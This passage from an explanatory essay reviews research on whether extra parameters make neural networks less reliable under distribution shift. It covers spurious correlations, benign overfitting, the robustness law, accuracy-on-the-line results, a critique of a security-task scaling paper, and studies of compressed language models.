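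A large network can follow either the background rule or the shape rule and memorise the pictures that the rule gets wrong. Either way, its training error is zero, however the developer weights the groups. But the background rule leaves 50 pictures to memorise and the shape rule leaves 200. Memorising more pictures takes larger parameter values, and training favours small ones, so the network learns the background rule. Memorising the 50 exceptions does not help it classify new ones.

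Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that can memorise examples through extra inputs of pure noise. They assume that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception to the spurious correlation and that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the real one. The classifier gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong when it has enough noise inputs, but can get less than a quarter wrong when it has none.

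The effect of size reversed when the researchers discarded pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. In the example above, this would leave 50 pictures of each kind, so a network would have to memorise 50 pictures if it used the background rule and only 20 if it used the shape rule. Larger networks now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data, and their average errors were almost the same. A stronger penalty on large weights also reduced large networks' worst-group error, but it raised their average error.

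Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of different sizes without weighting the groups. Developers often have to train this way because they do not know which groups exist. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of the setups. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. For example, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18. Size made no difference to worst-group performance in models trained from scratch.

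Extra capacity therefore did not create the reliance on spurious features in these experiments, since unweighted training produced it in small networks too. Extra capacity instead stopped weighted training from correcting the reliance, because that remedy works only when the network cannot fit every training example. Testing on inputs like the training data does not guard against the problem, because a model that uses the spurious feature can do better on them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off between test loss and independence from the spurious feature.

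### Shifts into directions that hardly varied in training

Memorised noise can also do harm without a spurious feature. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, label noise of variance σ² added only 0.006σ² to the error on new inputs, because the model had stored the noise in a million directions where inputs hardly vary.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, worked out what happens when they vary more. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Let k be the number of large directions, n the number of examples and R the effective number of small directions. If the shift multiplies the variance by α in the large directions and by β in the small ones, the error from label noise is, up to constant factors,

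σ² (αk/n + βn/R).

For that example's five large directions and 1,000 training examples, with α = 1 and the total variance of the small directions in training fixed at 10, this gives:

| Small directions | β | Error from label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.006σ² |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.1σ² |

Under distribution shift, fitting the noise in the training labels adds as much error as the label noise itself. Ordinary testing does not detect this because the fit is harmless on the test distribution. Having more surplus directions reduces the added error, because the fitted noise is spread across more of them.

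A shift can also reduce the error. Blurring a photograph removes fine detail, which lowers β, and adding random noise raises β. Mallinar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on small photographs until they fitted the training labels exactly. Blurring the test photographs made these classifiers more accurate, and adding noise made them less accurate.

One way to avoid the damage is principal component regression, which discards the small directions before fitting. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with ridge regression, which keeps every direction and can add a penalty on large weights, under shifts that put a lot of variance into the small directions. If the right answer depends mainly on the large directions, the error of principal component regression falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number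 of training examples. In some of these cases, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduces it at most tenfold rather than a hundredfold. For this kind of shift, removing surplus directions can therefore be better than adding more, provided that the developer knows which directions matter.

Two further papers study networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so hidden units can be added without changing the inputs. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model in which more training data removes the excess error on the test distribution but not under shift. Adding hidden units reduces the remaining error, as does averaging several separately trained networks. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni,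 Adlam and Pennington, 2021) proves that once such a network can fit its training data exactly, adding units never widens the gap between its error on ordinary inputs and its error under a harder shift.

The proof by Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes training without regularisation. When they added a penalty on large weights and chose the strength that gave the lowest error on ordinary inputs, the error under a severe shift could peak at an intermediate network size. When they chose the strength using the shifted inputs, the error only fell as the network grew. For very large networks, both methods select the same strength. A developer who tunes a medium-sized network on an ordinary test set may therefore choose the wrong strength for later inputs.

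In all these results, the shift does not depend on the particular network. Hao and colleagues contrast this with an attacker who looks for the most damaging small change to each input. They cite a proof by Hao and Zhang that networks which overfit benignly are extremely sensitive to such attacks, and that more overparameterisation makes this worse. An attacker can target the noise the network has stored, which a random change mostly misses.

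The linear theory also counts inputs rather than a network's parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers per picture and 50,000 training pictures, so a network trained on it has fewer inputs than examples however many weights it has. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks on artificial data and found that they behaved like the linear model only when there were more inputs than examples, regardless of the width of the hidden layers. Since most practical networks have many weights but relatively few inputs, the linear theory's warning and its reassurance do not directly apply to them.

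### Smoothness takes parameters

An attack that makes tiny changes to the input works only if the network's output changes steeply somewhere. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness as the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If L = 10, changing some inputs by 0.1 changes the output by about 1.

A small network that fits noisy data cannot avoid a large L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than their noise level, then, up to a logarithmic factor,

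L ≥ c · √(nd/p),

where c depends on the amount of noise and on how closely the model fits it. The idea of the proof is short:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. One with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions.
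3. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

With 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions, nd is six million. Ignoring constants, L is at least 10 for a model with 60,000 parameters, which is enough to fit the data. The bound falls to 3.2 with 600,000 parameters and reaches 1 only with six million. A model needs about d times as many parameters to fit the data smoothly as it needs to fit them at all, so capacity that looks redundant on the ordinary test may be necessary for stability.

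Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which other researchers trained networks to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law suggests that between one and ten million are needed, depending on how many dimensions the digits really occupy. For ImageNet it suggests 10 to 100 billion, but the networks researchers were training to resist attacks at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

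The theorem requires weights of reasonable size and inputs from a fairly regular distribution. Researchers are still extending it, for instance in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026). The theorem gives only a minimum for L, so a large network may still not be smooth. The minimum doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network fits the noise. The theorem probably matters little for pretraining large language models, which have far too few parameters to fit their data that closely.

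### Accuracy on one population and another

The most direct evidence on the clause comes from comparing many networks on the same two test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to the best image networks of the time. They plotted each model's accuracy on the test distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line:

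| Training data | Shifted test data | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in a similar way | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | New pictures collected in a similar way | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 53.6% |

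Changing a model's size only moved it along the line. For these shifts, a large network and a small one with the same test score should therefore have about the same accuracy under shift, which contradicts the clause. Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the same pattern in their random-feature model. Once the network can fit its data, its error under shift is a linear function of its ordinary error, with the same slope and intercept for any number of hidden units. The relation does not hold in networks too small to fit the data.

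Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On a tumour-detection task using tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Much of this variation remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so the random seed did not fully explain it. Training on artificially varied images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

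Models with higher accuracy on the test distribution usually have higher accuracy under shift, but noisy labels can reverse this relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious feature. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly, models with higher accuracy on the test distribution had lower accuracy under shift. The usual relation returned when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the models had fitted the errors. This partly supports the clause, since a model needs surplus capacity to fit wrong labels, but the harm came from using the capacity that way.

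A straight-line relation across a whole test set can also hide groups of shifted examples where the relation fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the lead researcher trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the best ordinary accuracy tended to get wrong. The examples formed meaningful groups, and the researchers separated out those that were simply hard to classify. This strengthens the evidence, because a search like this is bound to find some examples by chance.

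For language models, the evidence at the end of 2025 was less consistent. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OLMo2 and OPT families and tested them on several shifted datasets during training. They removed the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy could predict, then checked whether the remainders were correlated. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and its sign depended on the model. A good result on one shifted dataset is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

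### A claimed best size for security tasks

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) claims that language models do best on security tasks at an intermediate size. They argue that a security judgment often depends on an anomaly, such as a strange string in a web request. In their account, a small model has too little knowledge to interpret the anomaly. A large model has learned what normal text looks like so well that it corrects the anomaly internally, much as a reader overlooks a misprint, and the signal never reaches later layers.

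The paper expresses this as a product of two factors, K and R. K is the model's knowledge of normal data, which grows with size. R is the share of security information that survives inside the model, which is expected to shrink with size. The product of a rising and a falling quantity can peak but need not, and the paper assumes the product form. Its theorems give only limits on how well a model can correct an input and how much information can survive, but the derivation of the peak multiplies these limits as if they were exact values.

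One theorem also assumes that the model's internal representation depends on the input only through the corrected version, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption may not hold for a transformer, because its residual stream can carry uncorrected information about the original input past the early layers.

The first experiment used the Pythia models and a dataset of about 31,000 values from web requests, some normal and some containing attacks. At layers 8 and 12, the average representations of normal and attack values were closer together in larger models. But layer 12 is the end of a 12-layer model and a third of the way through a 36-layer one, so the comparison mixes different stages of processing. The distance between two averages is also a poor measure of information because it ignores the spread within each group. Two groups with averages 1 apart and spreads of 0.1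 are much easier to separate than two with averages 2 apart and spreads of 3.

In the second experiment, Tan, Cui and colleagues plotted the scores of twelve current models on one security benchmark against their total number of parameters, and found that mid-sized models scored best. The models also differ in training data and methods, among other things, so twelve points cannot establish a peak. The researchers fitted one fine-tuned model, StarCore, separately. It outperformed the others despite its smaller size, which suggests that training matters more here than the number of parameters. A convincing test would involve training models of several sizes on the same data and measuring their accuracy on several security tasks.

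### Shrinking a trained network

Compression tests the effect of network size by removing capacity instead of adding it. It usually harms performance outside the test distribution before it harms performance on the test set. This is evidence against the view that surplus capacity makes a network less reliable, because removing that capacity should then improve performance outside the test distribution, or at least not harm it.

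*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 compressed language models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, in the formats people download to run on their own computers. Each model was given 429 rare English words to define and use in sentences. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, some models became unusable. Every model with fewer than two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions it had previously got right, but usually far less of its ability to use the words in sentences. One model that had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song now wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

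Singh and colleagues found that models above about three billion parameters mostly kept their definitions of words. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 67%, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4%. In all eight small models tested on both common and rare words, the common words were affected less, and the difference was statistically significant in six. A widely used 4-bit format did no measurable damage to the definitions of any model with at least a billion parameters.

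Perplexity, the usual test of a compressed model, would not have shown which models were damaged. In one pair, compression raised perplexity by 45% and 48%, but the first model lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%.

Image classifiers behave similarly. According to Singh and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning and quantising these networks changed overall accuracy little, but the damage fell on a small set of examples of types that were rare in the training data. Average scores can miss damage in other ways too. Marchisio and colleagues found that quantised multilingual models did 1.7% worse in Japanese on automatic tests, but 16% worse when people judged their answers to realistic requests. In another study, by Hua and colleagues, up to 21% of answers to questions about social bias switched between biased and unbiased, although the overall score stayed the same.

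However, Singh and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Wu and colleagues, who compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in eleven ways. The models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about well-known people and things than on questions about obscure ones. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used models of different sizes and measured rarity differently, one by word frequency and the other by Wikipedia page views. Developers still cannot assume that compression preserves common knowledge.

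Compression sometimes improves behaviour on unusual inputs. Pruning can remove a backdoor that has its own neurons, but the benefit then comes from removing the backdoor, not from having a smaller network. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with high learning rates produced networks that relied less on spurious features and were easier to compress. Since the learning rate caused both effects, this is not evidence that compressing an existing network would make it rely less on spurious features.

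### Sorting the results by what varied

Many of these results seem to conflict because the experiments changed different things.

| What the researchers varied | Conditions | Effect of more capacity under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Rare groups weighted up (Sagawa and colleagues) | Harmful |
| Parameters | No weighting (Pham and colleagues) | Neutral or helpful |
| Parameters | Many image classifiers on natural shifts (Miller and colleagues) | Shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy |
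| Data | Groups cut to equal size (Sagawa and colleagues) | Helpful |
| Regularisation | Penalty tuned on ordinary inputs (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | Can be harmful at intermediate sizes |
| Type of shift | Independent of the network (Hao and colleagues) | Helpful |
| Type of shift | Chosen by an attacker (Hao and Zhang) | Harmful |

This resolves the apparent conflict between Sagawa et al. and Pham et al., since only Sagawa et al. weighted training examples in a way that loses its effect once a network fits them all. It also reconciles Bubeck and Sellke with the proof by Hao and Zhang. Only a large network can fit noisy data smoothly, but ordinary training may still produce a fit that an attacker can exploit. The networks that withstood attacks on handwritten digits were both large enough and trained against attacks.

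The compression results do not show whether a developer should start with a smaller network. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that loses rare words when compressed to 2.6 bits per weight had already learned them. A smaller model trained from scratch might never learn those words, but its developer could measure what it has learned without having to account for damage from compression.

On many natural shifts, a large network's test score is as good a guide as a small one's, so the last clause of the argument fails as a general rule. It holds in narrower cases, such as when a network uses its spare capacity to memorise exceptions or wrong labels. Nobody has yet explained why the tissue classifiers differ so much on images from a new hospital when photograph classifiers' accuracy under shift is linearly related to their test accuracy. The decisive comparison for large language models is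 also missing: it would take models of different sizes, trained on the same data and with equal scores on an ordinary test, and measure how widely their behaviour varies on many kinds of unusual input.
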